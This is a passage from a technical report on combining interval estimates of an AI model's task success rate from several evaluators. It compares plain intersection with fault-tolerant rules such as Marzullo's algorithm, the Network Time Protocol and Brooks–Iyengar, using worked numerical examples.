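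Evaluators can restore the guarantee by stating wider intervals. If each of K evaluators reports an interval with coverage 1 − α/K, the intersection has coverage of at least 1 − α. With four evaluators and a 95% target, each interval needs 98.75% coverage. If A to D stated 95% intervals and their errors were normally distributed, they would have to widen their margins by about 27%, and the intersection would grow from [36, 41] to about [34.4, 42.4].

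Without this correction, the narrowest intersections are the least reliable. Suppose two evaluators make independent, normally distributed errors and each correctly states a 95% margin of ±5. When they report the same value, the intersection is 10 points wide and contains the truth about 99% of the time. When they report values 8 points apart, such as 34 and 42, the intersection is only 2 points wide, [37, 39], and contains the truth about 42% of the time. If the bounds were hard, the true value would have to be between 37 and 39.

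An empty intersection reveals only a minority of the failures. If five evaluators have independent, normal errors and equal precision, and all correctly state their 95% intervals, the intervals have no point in common about 4% of the time. About 18% of the time, they intersect but the intersection excludes the true value.

### Adding one false bound

Set-membership researchers also have to deal with false bounds, which *Contractor Filters* (Rohou, 2026) calls outliers. Some rules for combining intervals allow a chosen number of outliers, and plain intersection is the special case where that number is zero.

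If even one interval doesn't contain the true value, the intersection can't contain it either, however many of the other intervals do. This is because the intersection lies inside every interval. It will therefore be either empty or a range that excludes the true value.

In the conflict case, E adds the interval [45, 49]. The largest lower end is now 45 and the smallest upper end is still 41, so the intersection is empty. Readers then have to decide what to do without a combined range.

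In the false-agreement case, F adds [40, 44] instead. The largest lower end rises from 36 to 40 while the smallest upper end remains 41, so the intersection is [40, 41]. It is one-fifth as wide as before and excludes the true rate of 38%. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model with a success rate above 39%. The intersection of the intervals from A through D, [36, 41], leaves open whether the safeguards are required. Adding F's report puts the whole intersection above 39%, which wrongly implies that they are.

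An error in the other direction could be more dangerous. If F had reported 34 ± 2, 4 points too low instead of 4 points too high, its interval would have been [32, 36]. The intersection with A to D would then be the single value 36. If the promise applied above 37%, the developer would conclude that the safeguards weren't needed, although the true rate is 38%. Li and colleagues warn that a set that is too large makes a controller overly cautious, while one that misses the true system may lead to unsafe behaviour.

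The rule is also easy to manipulate, because each evaluator can rule out any value. An evaluator who sees the reports of A to D before submitting its own can narrow the final result to any interval within [36, 41]. For example, a report of 36.5 ± 0.5 would reduce the combined range to [36, 37] without conflicting with any other evaluator's interval.

### How often does a false bound show?

The chance that an empty intersection exposes a false bound depends on how far the false interval is from the true value. Suppose that n evaluators state true hard bounds of ±r, with independent errors spread uniformly between −r and r. One more evaluator states ±s but reports a value that is too high by b, where b is greater than s. Its interval begins at θ + b − s, so it misses the true value by b − s. (If the reported value is too low, the calculation is the same in mirror image.)

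Each correct interval contains θ, so its lower end is at or below θ. It overlaps the false interval only if its upper end reaches the false interval's lower end, θ + b − s. An evaluator with error e has an upper end of θ + e + r, so its interval overlaps the false one if e is at least b − s − r. The errors that meet this condition span a length of 2r + s − b, out of a total range of 2r.

If all n correct intervals reach θ + b − s, that point lies in every interval and the intersection is non-empty. If even one of them falls short, the intersection is empty. Because the errors are independent, we can multiply the probabilities:

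P(non-empty) = ((2r + s − b) / 2r)ⁿ, when b − s is between 0 and 2r.

If the false interval misses the truth by more than 2r, the intersection is always empty.

With r = 6, s = 2 and n = 4, an error of 4 points, like F's, goes unnoticed with probability (10/12)⁴, or 48%. An error of 9 points, like E's, goes unnoticed with probability (5/12)⁴, or 3%. With the actual margins of A to D, two of which are ±5, these probabilities are 44% and 1.6%. The table shows the probability that the false bound goes unnoticed for several error sizes and numbers of correct evaluators, with the margins at ±6 and ±2.

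| Error of the false evaluator (points) | 2 correct evaluators | 4 correct evaluators | 10 correct evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 71% | 42% |
| 4 | 69% | 48% | 16% |
| 6 | 44% | 20% | 2% |
| 9 | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |

Checking for an empty intersection therefore catches large errors fairly reliably but misses many moderate ones. Catching a 4-point error with 95% probability would take 17 correct evaluators with margins of ±6, but the joint tests by government institutes produced at most two or three separate measurements of the same quantity. Narrower margins would also help. If the four correct evaluators had true margins of ±3 instead of ±6, the check would miss a 4-point error only 20% of the time.

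Assuming uniform errors somewhat overstates the chance of detection. An interval reveals another evaluator's moderate error only when its own error is large and in the opposite direction, and errors from limited numbers of attempts cluster closer to zero than uniform errors do. If the four correct evaluators had normal errors with a 95% margin of ±6, F's error would go unnoticed about 67% of the time, and E's about 2% of the time. Errors shared between evaluators would make detection even harder.

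With enough data, false bounds eventually become detectable. *Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of set-membership estimation in which the engineer assumes a size for the random noise. If the assumption is right, the set of possible values shrinks to the true one as data accumulate. If the assumed noise is too large, the set may never shrink to a single value. If it is too small, the set eventually becomes empty, and the engineer learns that the assumption was wrong. Similarly, in the detection formula, the probability of a non-empty intersection falls towards zero as n grows. This is little help to someone who has only three or four reports of one success rate.

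### Spurious precision

A false interval that goes unnoticed also tends to leave a narrow intersection. With four correct margins of ±6 and a fifth evaluator that states ±2 but has an error like F's, the intersections that aren't empty average about 1.8 points wide. If the ±2 margin had been correct, with the error spread uniformly within it, the average would have been about 2.6 points. A reader who judged quality by width would therefore usually prefer the false result.

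When all the margins are equal, the width of the intersection is twice the margin minus the spread of the reported values, so evaluators who disagree more produce a narrower result. This makes sense if every bound is true, because reports can then be far apart only if some evaluators erred almost as far as their margins allow, and few true values are consistent with that. But a false bound can also increase the spread, so a narrow intersection alone doesn't show whether the evaluators have located the true value precisely or are close to contradicting each other.

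Econometricians call this problem spurious precision. They often work with data that can't determine a quantity exactly but can put limits on it. A moment-inequality model expresses each limit as a condition that some average must satisfy. The identified set contains the values that satisfy every condition, so it is an intersection. The model is misspecified if one of its assumptions is false, which is similar to one evaluator reporting a false bound.

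Andrews and Kwon show in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models* that standard confidence sets can be spuriously precise when the identified set is empty, meaning that the model's conditions contradict each other. With limited data, the margins for sampling error may still leave a few values that seem to satisfy all the conditions. The false-agreement case is similar. If F's error comes from its set-up, more attempts would bring its result closer to 42% and the results of A to D closer to 38%, making the contradiction obvious. With the current margins, the intervals still overlap narrowly.

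Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, calls a misleadingly small confidence region "arguably worse" than an empty one. A confidence region usually contains every value that a statistical test fails to reject. If the test rejects all values, the region is empty and the researcher knows something is wrong. But if the test barely fails to reject a few values, the region is small and looks like a precise finding. In the setting he studies, with one lower and one upper limit, the best available test for misspecification adds no information, because it only checks whether the region is empty.

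Andrews and Kwon also find that tests for misspecification have low power, meaning that they often fail to detect a wrong model. Passing one is not necessarily evidence that the model is right. A non-empty intersection is similarly weak evidence that every bound is true. Suppose a reader initially believes there is a 20% chance that the fifth evaluator has made an error like F's, and that otherwise all the bounds are true. Learning that the intersection is non-empty should reduce this chance to about 11%. The size of the reduction depends on the probability that such an error would make the intersection empty, which the combined range doesn't show.

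Combining only some of the reports can produce a misleadingly narrow range even when the full set would reveal a conflict. In the conflict case, all five intervals have no point in common, but A, C and E overlap in [45, 46]. Combining only those three gives a range one point wide whose nearest end is 7 points from the truth, while combining A, B, C and D gives [36, 41]. *Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (2020) proves a related result for models built from intersecting limits. If the full set of conditions is contradictory, two researchers who each use a weaker version of the model can get narrow results that contradict each other, and even a single-point result may have nothing to do with the true value. Such selection could easily happen with AI evaluations, since contracts can prevent some evaluators from publishing their results.

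Spurious precision was still an open problem in econometrics when the survey *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) called for general methods that avoid it. Stoye's solution for the case of one lower and one upper limit is an interval with a minimum length. He widens the range between the two estimated limits by 1.64 standard errors at each end. He also calculates a weighted average of the limits, giving more weight to the more precise one, and adds 1.96 of its own standard errors on either side. The final interval includes every value in either range. (These multipliers apply when the errors in the two limits are uncorrelated and the target coverage is 95%.)

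If the limits contradict each other, the interval still covers a compromise between them at the stated rate. Stoye acknowledges that it may be unclear why anyone should care about this compromise when the model is wrong. His method also assumes that the errors in both limits are roughly normal. He considers this unlikely when each limit is the largest or smallest of several estimates, as in the intersection rule. A minimum width would make the interval in the false-agreement case wider than [40, 41], but F's report would still shift it away from 38.

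## What follows when the intervals have no common point?

Plain intersection gives no answer in the conflict case, where evaluators A to D report 40 ± 6, 36 ± 5, 42 ± 6 and 39 ± 5, and E reports 47 ± 2. A reader can widen the margins, drop some of the reports, keep every value that falls in at least one interval, or ask for new measurements. The sensible choice depends on why the intervals conflict.

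### What an empty intersection proves

Either at least one of the five intervals misses the true value, or the evaluators measured different quantities, for example because E tested a later checkpoint or used a different harness. In the second case, 47 ± 2 could be right for E's set-up and the other reports right for theirs.

When several intervals on a line have no common point, at least two of them don't overlap. This is the one-dimensional case of Helly's theorem. The proof uses the interval with the largest lower end and the interval with the smallest upper end. If these two overlapped, the largest lower end would be no higher than the smallest upper end, so every interval would contain the values between them. Since the intervals have no common point, these two can't overlap. Here they are E's, which starts at 45, and B's, which ends at 41. D's interval ends at 44, so it doesn't overlap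 E's either. The other eight pairs overlap.

So either E's bound is false, or B's and D's both are. The first explanation requires fewer errors, but the intervals can't show that it is correct. Masten and Poirier (2018) similarly note in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* that when data contradict an economic model's assumptions, any combination of those assumptions may be false.

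If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, a conflict can also arise by chance. With five equally precise and correctly stated intervals, this happens about 4% of the time. In the conflict case, however, B and E differ by 11 points, which is about 4 times the standard error of the difference (2.75 points). For a given pair of evaluators, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 comparisons, so something else is almost certainly wrong.

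The conflict is worth taking seriously even if any group of evaluators would contradict each other after enough attempts. Economists sometimes make a similar argument to defend rejected models, saying that any model would be rejected given a large enough sample. Masten and Poirier reply that some weaker set of assumptions always survives. They also cite a comparison by Heckman and Hotz, in which models that failed such tests gave estimates much further from experimental results than models that passed did.

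### Widening the margins until the intervals meet

One way to restore agreement is to multiply every margin by the same factor. Two evaluators who report values xᵢ and xⱼ with margins mᵢ and mⱼ will have intervals that just touch when the factor is

|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (mᵢ + mⱼ).

By Helly's theorem, all the intervals share a point if every pair does, so the required factor is the largest of these ratios. The ratio is 11/7, or about 1.57, for B and E, 8/7 for D and E, and below 1 for all other pairs. With a factor of 11/7, B's interval ends at 43.9% and E's starts there, so the intersection is that single value, which is almost 6 points above the true rate of 38%.

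B and E, the most discordant pair, determine the result, and A, C and D have no influence. The meeting point is a weighted average of B's and E's values, with E getting five-sevenths of the weight because it states a smaller margin. If E had claimed ± 1, the intervals would have met at 45.2, even further from the true value. Under this rule, an evaluator gains influence by understating its margin. The intersection doesn't include 38 until the factor reaches 4.5, when it runs from 38 to 56.

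The factor is more useful as a measure of agreement. *Consistency Analysis for Massively Inconsistent Datasets in Bound-to-Bound Data Collaboration* (Hegde, Li and colleagues, 2017) uses a version of it to compare models of burning gases with laboratory measurements that have hard bounds. It measures how far all the bounds could shrink before no model fits the data, or how far they must grow before one does. In the running example, the margins of A to D could all shrink by 45% and still leave a common point. With F included, the margins could shrink by only 14%. The 14% figure gives some warning of F's error even though the intersection isn't empty, but it doesn't prove an error, since evaluators with correct margins sometimes disagree this much.

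Hegde and colleagues also tried widening each bound separately and looking for the smallest total change. In the conflict case, the answer depends on how we measure a change. In percentage points, the smallest total is 4, and there are many ways to achieve it. For example, we could lower E's lower end from 45 to 41, or lower it to 44 and raise B's upper end to 44. If we instead measure each change as a share of the interval's width, lowering E's lower end to 41 is a 100% change, while raising B's and D's upper ends to 45 is a 40% change for B and a 10% change for D. The smallest total change then widens the intervals of the two correct evaluators and leaves E's false bound as it is.

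Even adjusting only E's interval leaves the single value 41, which is 3 points too high. The smallest sufficient change always makes the intervals meet at a single point. Hegde and colleagues urge caution about such a result because its apparent certainty comes from the mathematics, not physical evidence.

Their tests show that the faulty bound can be hard to find. When they planted one error among 50 random constraints on 15 unknowns, the method flagged exactly that constraint in the vast majority of 10,000 trials. With four planted errors, it typically flagged all four along with about four correct constraints. They also constructed a simple example in which the method always flags the wrong constraint, however large the error.

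Hegde and colleagues found similar ambiguity in real combustion data. In one dataset with 77 constraints, lowering a single bound by 1.5% made all the constraints consistent, but so did leaving that bound unchanged and raising two others by about 1% and 2%. For a second dataset with 159 constraints, they used an older method that repeatedly deletes the constraint with the most influence on the conflict. It removed 73 constraints before the rest were consistent. Deleting the second most influential constraint each time removed only 56. They conclude that choosing between such repairs requires expert knowledge of which experiments are reliable.

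### Dropping reports until the rest agree

Readers can also leave out whole reports. A maximal consistent subset is a group of intervals that share at least one point, and to which no other interval can be added without losing every shared point. The conflict case has two:

- A, B, C and D, with the intersection [36, 41]
- A, C and E, with the intersection [45, 46]

*Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* applies the same idea to economic assumptions and recommends reporting the results of all such groups together. Here, the success rate would be either 36 to 41% or 45 to 46%. A claim is robust if it holds for every group, so "at least 36%" is robust, but "below 45%" is not, because it fails for the second group.

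The combined result contains the true value if no false interval overlaps the intersection of the correct ones. E meets this condition because its interval starts 4 points above [36, 41], but F does not. Dropping reports fixes only conflicts that leave the intervals with no common point. In the false-agreement case, all five intervals overlap, so the only maximal consistent subset is the whole group, and its intersection is still [40, 41].

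Many readers would prefer the larger group, which in the conflict case gives the correct answer, [36, 41]. Measurement laboratories refine this choice by using a chi-squared test to decide which results are consistent. But when only two or three evaluators have measured a quantity, the groups could realistically be the same size. For example, if only B, C and E had reported, B and C would agree on [36, 41], and C and E would agree on [45, 48].

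### Keeping every value that a report allows

The most cautious response is to take the span of all the intervals, from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end, which is [31, 49] in the conflict case. This span contains the true value if at least one of the five intervals does, so up to four evaluators can be wrong.

The drawback is that the range is 18 points wide, and a single evaluator can make it wider. A sixth report of 80 ± 2 would extend it to [31, 82].

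Covariance union, which Jeffrey Uhlmann developed for merging data from several sensors, is the equivalent for estimates that come with variances. If evaluator i reports the value xᵢ with standard error σᵢ, the method looks for a central value u and a variance V such that

V ≥ σᵢ² + (u − xᵢ)² for every i,

and picks the u that allows the smallest V. The added term is the squared distance from the central value to each report, so V is large enough whichever report is right. If the margins in the conflict case are 95% intervals, covariance union gives 41.3 ± 11.4. This is wider than the span, because the result must allow for both E's distance from the centre and E's own sampling error.

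### The falsification adaptive set

Masten and Poirier looked for a result that is less cautious than the span but doesn't require anyone to decide which assumption failed. They study instrumental variables, which economists use to estimate effects such as the effect of roads on trade. An instrument, perhaps an old road plan, is assumed to influence trade only through the roads. With several instruments, economists get several estimates of the same effect, and if these differ, at least one instrument must also influence trade in some other way.

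Masten and Poirier's method allows each instrument a limited violation of this assumption. Many combinations of limits are just large enough to reconcile the estimates, so reducing any limit would bring back the contradiction. They call the set of these combinations the falsification frontier. The falsification adaptive set contains every value of the effect that is consistent with some point on the frontier. In their basic model, it is the range from the smallest to the largest single-instrument estimate, which is a single value if the estimates all agree.

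We can apply this to evaluators in two ways. The first starts by assuming that every stated bound is true, then widens each one separately by as little as possible. The possible values then run from 41, where only E's bound has to change, to 45, where only B's and D's do. The falsification adaptive set is therefore [41, 45], which runs from the smallest upper end to the largest lower end and excludes 38.

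Dropping whole reports gave [36, 41] and [45, 46], which share only the values 41 and 45 with this set. Minimal widening assumes that the true value lies just outside a false bound, while dropping a report assumes that its bound tells us nothing about the true value. The second assumption is more plausible if E's harness or scoring was faulty, because the size of such errors is unrelated to the stated margin. E's actual error of 9 points is 4.5 times its margin. Masten and Poirier call their set optimistic because it assumes that the violations are no larger than necessary.

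The second way is closer to their own model. It ignores the stated margins, so overconfident margins can't affect the result, and starts by assuming that every reported value is exactly right. The falsification adaptive set then runs from the lowest reported value to the highest, [36, 47], and contains 38. This range contains the true value unless every evaluator errs in the same direction. If A to D make independent errors that are equally likely to be high or low, all four err in the same direction as E one time in sixteen. The range then contains the true value about 94% of the time, however large E's error is. Shared errors would lower this figure.

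Because the true violations may be larger than the minimum, Masten and Poirier recommend checking how much further the assumptions can be relaxed before a conclusion fails. For example, the conclusion that the success rate is at most 45% holds however far we widen E's bound alone, because B's interval still ends at 41%. If we instead widen every margin by a common factor, the intervals meet at a factor of 1.57, and the conclusion fails once the factor exceeds 1.8. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the belief that only E's bound is wrong.

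### What a never-empty interval still covers

Stoye developed his never-empty interval after researchers asked him about a real case of contradictory limits. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth had estimated lower and upper limits on people's behaviour in economic experiments. For effort on a task without a bonus, they estimated a lower limit of 0.343 and an upper limit of 0.331. Stoye's method gives the interval [0.318, 0.356]. The estimated limits crossed by so little that no test would have rejected the model, so the true limits may well have been in the right order. If they were, the interval has its usual 95% coverage of the true value.

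To illustrate the conflict case, we can treat E's 47 as an estimated lower limit and B's 36 as an estimated upper limit. Stoye's method then gives 43.9 ± 2.0, or about [41.8, 45.9]. Common widening gives the same centre, because both methods choose the value that minimises the largest violation relative to the stated margins.

This interval misses 38%, yet it can still satisfy its guarantee. Suppose that over many repetitions B's results would average 38%, while E's would average 47% because of its faulty set-up. The weighted average is 44.4%, and the interval covers that value 95% of the time. Econometricians call this a pseudo-true value, the value a method estimates when its assumptions are false. Here it depends on E's error and on the margins B and E state. Picking B and E because they conflict the most weakens even this guarantee.

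*Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments* (2018) gives a way to tell the two situations apart when more data are available. It relaxes contradictory conditions just enough to make them compatible. The result remains valid for the true value if the necessary relaxation shrinks faster than 1/√n as the number of observations n grows, and otherwise only for a pseudo-true value. With AI evaluators, this would mean checking whether the conflict fades as they all make more attempts. In the conflict case it would persist, because E's results would stay close to 47%.

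### Zadeh's example

Some methods never produce an empty result because they discard the contradictory part of the evidence and rescale the rest. The best-known warning against this is computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh's criticism of Dempster's rule, a method for combining degrees of belief from independent sources.

In his example, two doctors examine the same patient. The first is 99% sure of meningitis and gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. The second is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour a 1% chance. Dempster's rule multiplies their degrees of belief for every combination of diagnoses, then discards every combination in which the diagnoses contradict each other, such as meningitis with concussion. The discarded combinations account for 99.99% of the total. The only one left is that both doctors are right about a tumour, with a value of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. Dividing this by the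 remaining total, which is also 0.01%, gives a 100% degree of belief in a tumour, which both doctors considered very unlikely.

Rescaling can have a similar effect on success rates. If we represent B's and E's reports as bell curves, multiply them and rescale the product, we get 45.5 ± 1.9. This margin is smaller than either evaluator's own, and it would be the same if both had reported 40%, so the result doesn't show that they disagreed.

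Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the conclusion is correct if both doctors are completely reliable, since a tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible. This is a fair point, so the problem is the assumption of complete reliability. If each doctor instead has a 5% chance of being unreliable, and an unreliable opinion carries no information, Dempster's rule gives meningitis and concussion about 48% each and a tumour about 1%. A small allowance for error, made before combining the opinions, removes the false certainty, but plain intersection makes no such allowance.

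### Reporting the conflict and measuring again

Another option is to report the empty intersection as the result. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) does this in a different setting, where the choices of AI shopping agents are used to infer which product improvement customers would value more. Its method calculates the range of answers that fit all the bounds on the data. If no answer fits, the software returns a failure, because empty sets "must not become confident recommendations".

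Gupta also counts these failures when calculating how often the method works. In 14,400 simulated datasets, each analysed in three ways, 84 of the calculations had no solution. The simulated data met all the method's assumptions, so these failures arose by chance. Leaving out such cases would make a method look better than it is. With five independent 95% intervals of equal precision, for example, ignoring the empty results would raise the apparent coverage of plain intersection from 77% to about 81%. Gupta's paper is a preprint by a single author and doesn't deal with safety evaluations, but the same way of counting failures applies to any rule that can return an empty set.

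Reporting a failure is most useful if it leads to new measurements that could explain the conflict. More attempts with the same set-ups would help only if chance caused the gap, which is very unlikely at 4 standard errors. B and E should first check that they tested the same model version on the same tasks, with the same tools and token budget. They could then score each other's transcripts. If their scores for the same transcripts differ, the scoring rule explains at least part of the gap. If the scores agree, each evaluator could run the other's harness. The institutes in the November 2024 pilot traced their disagreement on GSM8K in a similar way.

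This takes time, and a developer may have to decide before it is finished. If the developer has promised extra safeguards above 45%, the agreement among A to D suggests that they aren't required, but E's whole interval lies at or above that threshold. Unless the safeguards are very burdensome, it is usually sensible to apply them until someone has explained E's result.

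## How do rules that tolerate a set number of wrong intervals work?

With a fault-tolerant rule, we assume that at most f of the n stated intervals are wrong, without knowing which, and keep every value that lies in at least n − f of the intervals. Plain intersection needs the stronger assumption that all n are correct. With five evaluators and f = 1, we keep every value that lies in at least four intervals.

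*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) describes the best-known rule of this kind, which Marzullo first developed for clock synchronisation in his 1984 doctoral thesis. A computer that asks another computer for the time can often put a hard bound around the answer, because message delays and clock drift are limited. But a broken clock can be wrong by any amount without its stated bound showing it. The 1990 paper extends the rule to thermometers, pressure gauges and other sensors that report intervals.

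### The counting rule step by step

1. List the lower and upper ends of all n intervals. Mark each lower end +1 and each upper end −1.
2. Sort the list from smallest to largest. If a lower and an upper end are equal, put the lower end first, so that intervals that only touch still count as overlapping.
3. Go up the list and add the marks. The running total is the number of intervals that have started and not yet ended.
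4. The first value at which the total reaches n − f is the lower end of the result.
5. Go down the list from the top in the same way, counting +1 for upper ends and −1 for lower ends. The first value at which this total reaches n − f is the upper end of the result.

In the conflict case, the upward pass looks like this:

| Value (%) | What happens | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | B starts | 1 |
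| 34 | A and D start | 3 |
| 36 | C starts | 4 |
| 41 | B ends | 3 |
| 44 | D ends | 2 |
| 45 | E starts | 3 |
| 46 | A ends | 2 |
| 48 | C ends | 1 |
| 49 | E ends | 0 |

With f = 1, the total has to reach 4. The lowest value where it does is 36 and the highest is 41, so the result is [36, 41], the same range that A to D give without E. With f = 2, a total of 3 is enough, and the result is [34, 46].

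That second range includes some values that can't be right. Only A and C allow the values between 44 and 45, so three bounds would be false if the true rate were there. The values that at least three evaluators allow are [34, 44] and [45, 46]. Marzullo fills the gap because a control program expects a single interval, but readers of evaluation results can keep the two parts separate.

In the false-agreement case, the rule gives [36, 44] with f = 1 and [34, 44] with f = 2. Both intervals contain the true rate of 38%, which the plain intersection, [40, 41], excludes.

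### Why the result contains the true value

If at most f of the n intervals miss the true value, at least n − f contain it, so the rule keeps that value. Rushby (2002) checked this argument with a computer proof system in *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*.

We can't safely discard any value that the rule keeps. Each one lies in at least n − f intervals, so it could be the true value with at most f false bounds. If no value lies in that many intervals, more than f bounds are false and the assumption is wrong. The conflict case is an example with f = 0.

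The rule can also identify some false bounds. If the assumption about f is right, any interval that doesn't overlap the result must be false. In the conflict case with f = 1, E's interval must be false because [45, 49] lies outside [36, 41]. With f = 2, the test identifies no false intervals, since B and D might be the ones that are wrong. In the false-agreement case, the test misses F because its interval lies inside the result. Marzullo warns that the test will probably miss some faulty sensors.

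### How wide can the result be?

Both ends of the result lie in at least n − f intervals, so at most f intervals miss the lower end and at most f miss the upper end. At least n − 2f intervals therefore contain both ends, and the result can't be wider than any of these. Marzullo draws two conclusions:

- If f is below n/2, at least one interval contains the whole result. The result is no wider than that interval, which may itself be faulty.
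- If f is below n/3, then n − 2f is greater than f, so at least one of the intervals that contain the result is correct. The result is no wider than that correct interval.

Once f reaches n/2, there is no limit on the result's width. The false intervals can then meet the n − f requirement by themselves, and if they overlap far from the truth, the result stretches to include that overlap.

The gap between n/2 and n/3 arises because Marzullo also counts a sensor as faulty when its interval contains the true value but is much too wide. In *How to reconcile fault-tolerant interval intersection with the Lipschitz condition*, Schmid and Schossmaier (2001) distinguish these over-wide intervals from false ones. A false interval lies entirely on one side of the true value, so it can extend past only one end of the result, while an over-wide interval can extend past both. They show that 2f + 1 sources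 are enough to keep the result inside a correct interval when f intervals are false, but 3f + 1 are needed when f are over-wide.

Uselessly wide margins therefore do more harm here than under plain intersection. Suppose a third evaluator joins A and B and reports [0, 100]. Under plain intersection, the third report has no effect and the result is [34, 41]. With f = 1, the counting rule keeps every value that at least two evaluators allow. Since the third allows every value, the result is [31, 46], which is wider than A's or B's own interval. Evaluators who plan to use such a rule should agree on a maximum margin.

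Tolerating false bounds also makes the result less precise. Marzullo shows that when n = 2f + 1 (for example, three evaluators with f = 1, or five with f = 2) and the rule cannot identify any of the intervals as false, the result is at least as wide as the narrowest single interval. The extra evaluators then protect against error but do not improve precision.

### Fixing the tolerance beforehand

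A common version of Marzullo's algorithm finds the largest number of intervals that share a point and returns the range they share. This amounts to choosing the smallest f that gives a result, so the user doesn't have to set f.

In the conflict case, at most four intervals overlap, so this version returns [36, 41], which is correct. But in the false-agreement case, all five overlap, so it sets f to 0 and returns [40, 41]. It gives the same result as plain intersection whenever all the intervals overlap, so it fails when a false bound causes no conflict.

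Choosing f by hand after seeing the reports has the same problem, and it also lets readers choose the conclusion. In the false-agreement case, if safeguards were promised above 39%, f = 0 would require them, while f = 1 would leave the question open. A reader could defend either choice, so the evaluators should agree on f before they report.

They can still publish the results for other values of f. Rama Murthy (2014) points out in *Towards a Theory of Granular Sets* that these results are nested, each containing the ones for smaller f. He also suggests treating the number of faulty intervals as random, which would give each range a probability.

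The Network Time Protocol, which sets computer clocks over the internet, also lets the data determine f. It starts with f = 0 and raises f until at least n − f intervals overlap and at most f of the reported values lie outside the resulting range. If f reaches half the number of sources, it reports a failure.

In the false-agreement case, [40, 41] leaves out the values reported by B, C, D and F, so the protocol's rule rejects it and returns [36, 44] with f = 1. In the conflict case, [36, 41] leaves out two values, C's 42 and E's 47, so f rises to 2 and the result is [34, 46].

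The safeguard works here because the false range is narrow enough to exclude most of the reported values. It would not help if the correct evaluators erred in the same direction as the false one. Suppose three evaluators report 41 ± 6, 42 ± 5 and 42 ± 2, and only the last bound is false. The intersection, [40, 44], contains all three reported values, so the protocol's rule would accept it with f = 0.

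### Small changes in the reports

Another weakness of the counting rule, noticed by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport in 1987, is that a small change in one evaluator's report can make the result jump. In the conflict case with f = 1, the result is [36, 41] as long as E reports more than 46. At 46, E's interval touches D's, so four evaluators allow the value 44 and the upper end jumps from 41 to 44. Rounding a measurement of 46.4% to 46% would be enough to cause this jump.

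Lamport worried that two computers reading the same clocks at slightly different moments might get very different results. Rushby adds that a sudden jump in a sensor reading can pass through to the machinery it controls and affect its safety. For AI evaluations, the main risk is that a trivial correction to one report could reverse a decision.

Schmid and Schossmaier solved this problem with a simpler rule. The lower end of the combined interval is the (f + 1)th largest reported lower end, and the upper end is the (f + 1)th smallest reported upper end. With f = 1, these are the second-largest lower end and the second-smallest upper end. In the conflict case, the lower ends are 45, 36, 34, 34 and 31, and the upper ends are 41, 44, 46, 48 and 49, so the result is [36, 44]. The false-agreement case gives the same interval.

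The interval this endpoint rule produces also contains the true value. If the true value were below the interval's lower end, at least f + 1 of the reported intervals would start above the true value and so be wrong, which is more than the rule allows. The same argument applies at the upper end. The rule is also stable. If no reported end moves by more than some amount, neither end of the result does. For example, moving every number in a list by at most 1 can't move the second largest by more than 1. This is a form of Lipschitz condition.

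The endpoint rule's stability makes it less precise. In the conflict case it gives [36, 44], while the counting rule gives [36, 41]. Schmid and Schossmaier prove that no safe and stable rule can do better, and we can see why in the conflict case. If we widen all five intervals by half a point at each end, E's interval touches D's at 44.5. At least four intervals then contain 35.5 and at least four contain 44.5, so any safe rule must return a range that includes both. Since the reported ends moved by only half a point, the ends of a stable rule's result can have moved by no more than that, so its result on the original reports must have included at least [36, 44].

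We can recover the lost precision by removing intervals that must be false. If f = 1 and the counting rule shows that E is false, none of the other four reports can be false, so the endpoint rule with f = 0 gives [36, 41]. Schmid and Schossmaier recommend removing false intervals first wherever possible. But this brings back the jump, because we can no longer identify E as false once its interval touches D's.

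The Brooks–Iyengar algorithm, published in 1996, also produces a single best value. It divides the number line into regions according to how many intervals cover them, and drops those covered by fewer than n − f. It then averages the midpoints of the remaining regions, weighting each by the number of intervals that cover it. With f = 1, only [36, 41] remains in the conflict case, and the best value is 38.5. In the false-agreement case, three regions remain:

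- [36, 40], covered by four intervals, with midpoint 38
- [40, 41], covered by five, with midpoint 40.5
- [41, 44], covered by four, with midpoint 42.5

The weighted average is 524.5/13, or about 40.3. This is further from 38 than the plain average of the five reported values, 39.8, because the narrow region that F helped to create gets the largest weight. The algorithm's output also jumps when E's interval starts to overlap D's, since a tiny new region then gets as much weight as [36, 41].

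The table compares the rules and includes a variant of the conflict case in which E reports 45.9 instead of 47. Each rule's output stays the same until E's value crosses 46, so any difference between the first two result columns is a sudden jump.

| Rule | Conflict case (E reports 47) | Same, but E reports 45.9 | False-agreement case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain intersection | empty | empty | [40, 41] |
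| Largest agreeing group | [36, 41] | tie: [36, 41] or [43.9, 44] | [40, 41] |
| Counting rule, f = 1 | [36, 41] | [36, 44] | [36, 44] |
| Endpoint rule, f = 1 | [36, 44] | [36, 44] | [36, 44] |
| Network Time Protocol | [34, 46] | [36, 44] | [36, 44] |
| Brooks–Iyengar value, f = 1 | 38.5 | 41.2 | 40.3 |

### Several quantities at once

Evaluators often measure more than one property of a model, such as its success rates at hacking and at fraud. Each evaluator's report is then a box with one interval per property. The relaxed intersection is the set of points that lie in all but at most f of the boxes. *Masking Failures of Multidimensional Sensors* (Chew and Marzullo, 1990) studies the same problem for sensors.

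Combining whole boxes can give a narrower result than combining each property separately. Suppose three evaluators report these intervals:

| Evaluator | Hacking (%) | Fraud (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First | [30, 40] | [50, 60] |
| Second | [35, 45] | [55, 65] |
| Third | [38, 50] | [70, 80] |

With f = 1 and each property treated separately, the hacking rate is in [35, 45]. But the third evaluator disagrees with both of the others about fraud. If at most one evaluator has made any error, it must be the third, and the first two put the hacking rate in [35, 40]. This reasoning requires f to limit the number of evaluators with an error in either property, which is a stronger assumption than allowing one error per property.

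### One dishonest evaluator

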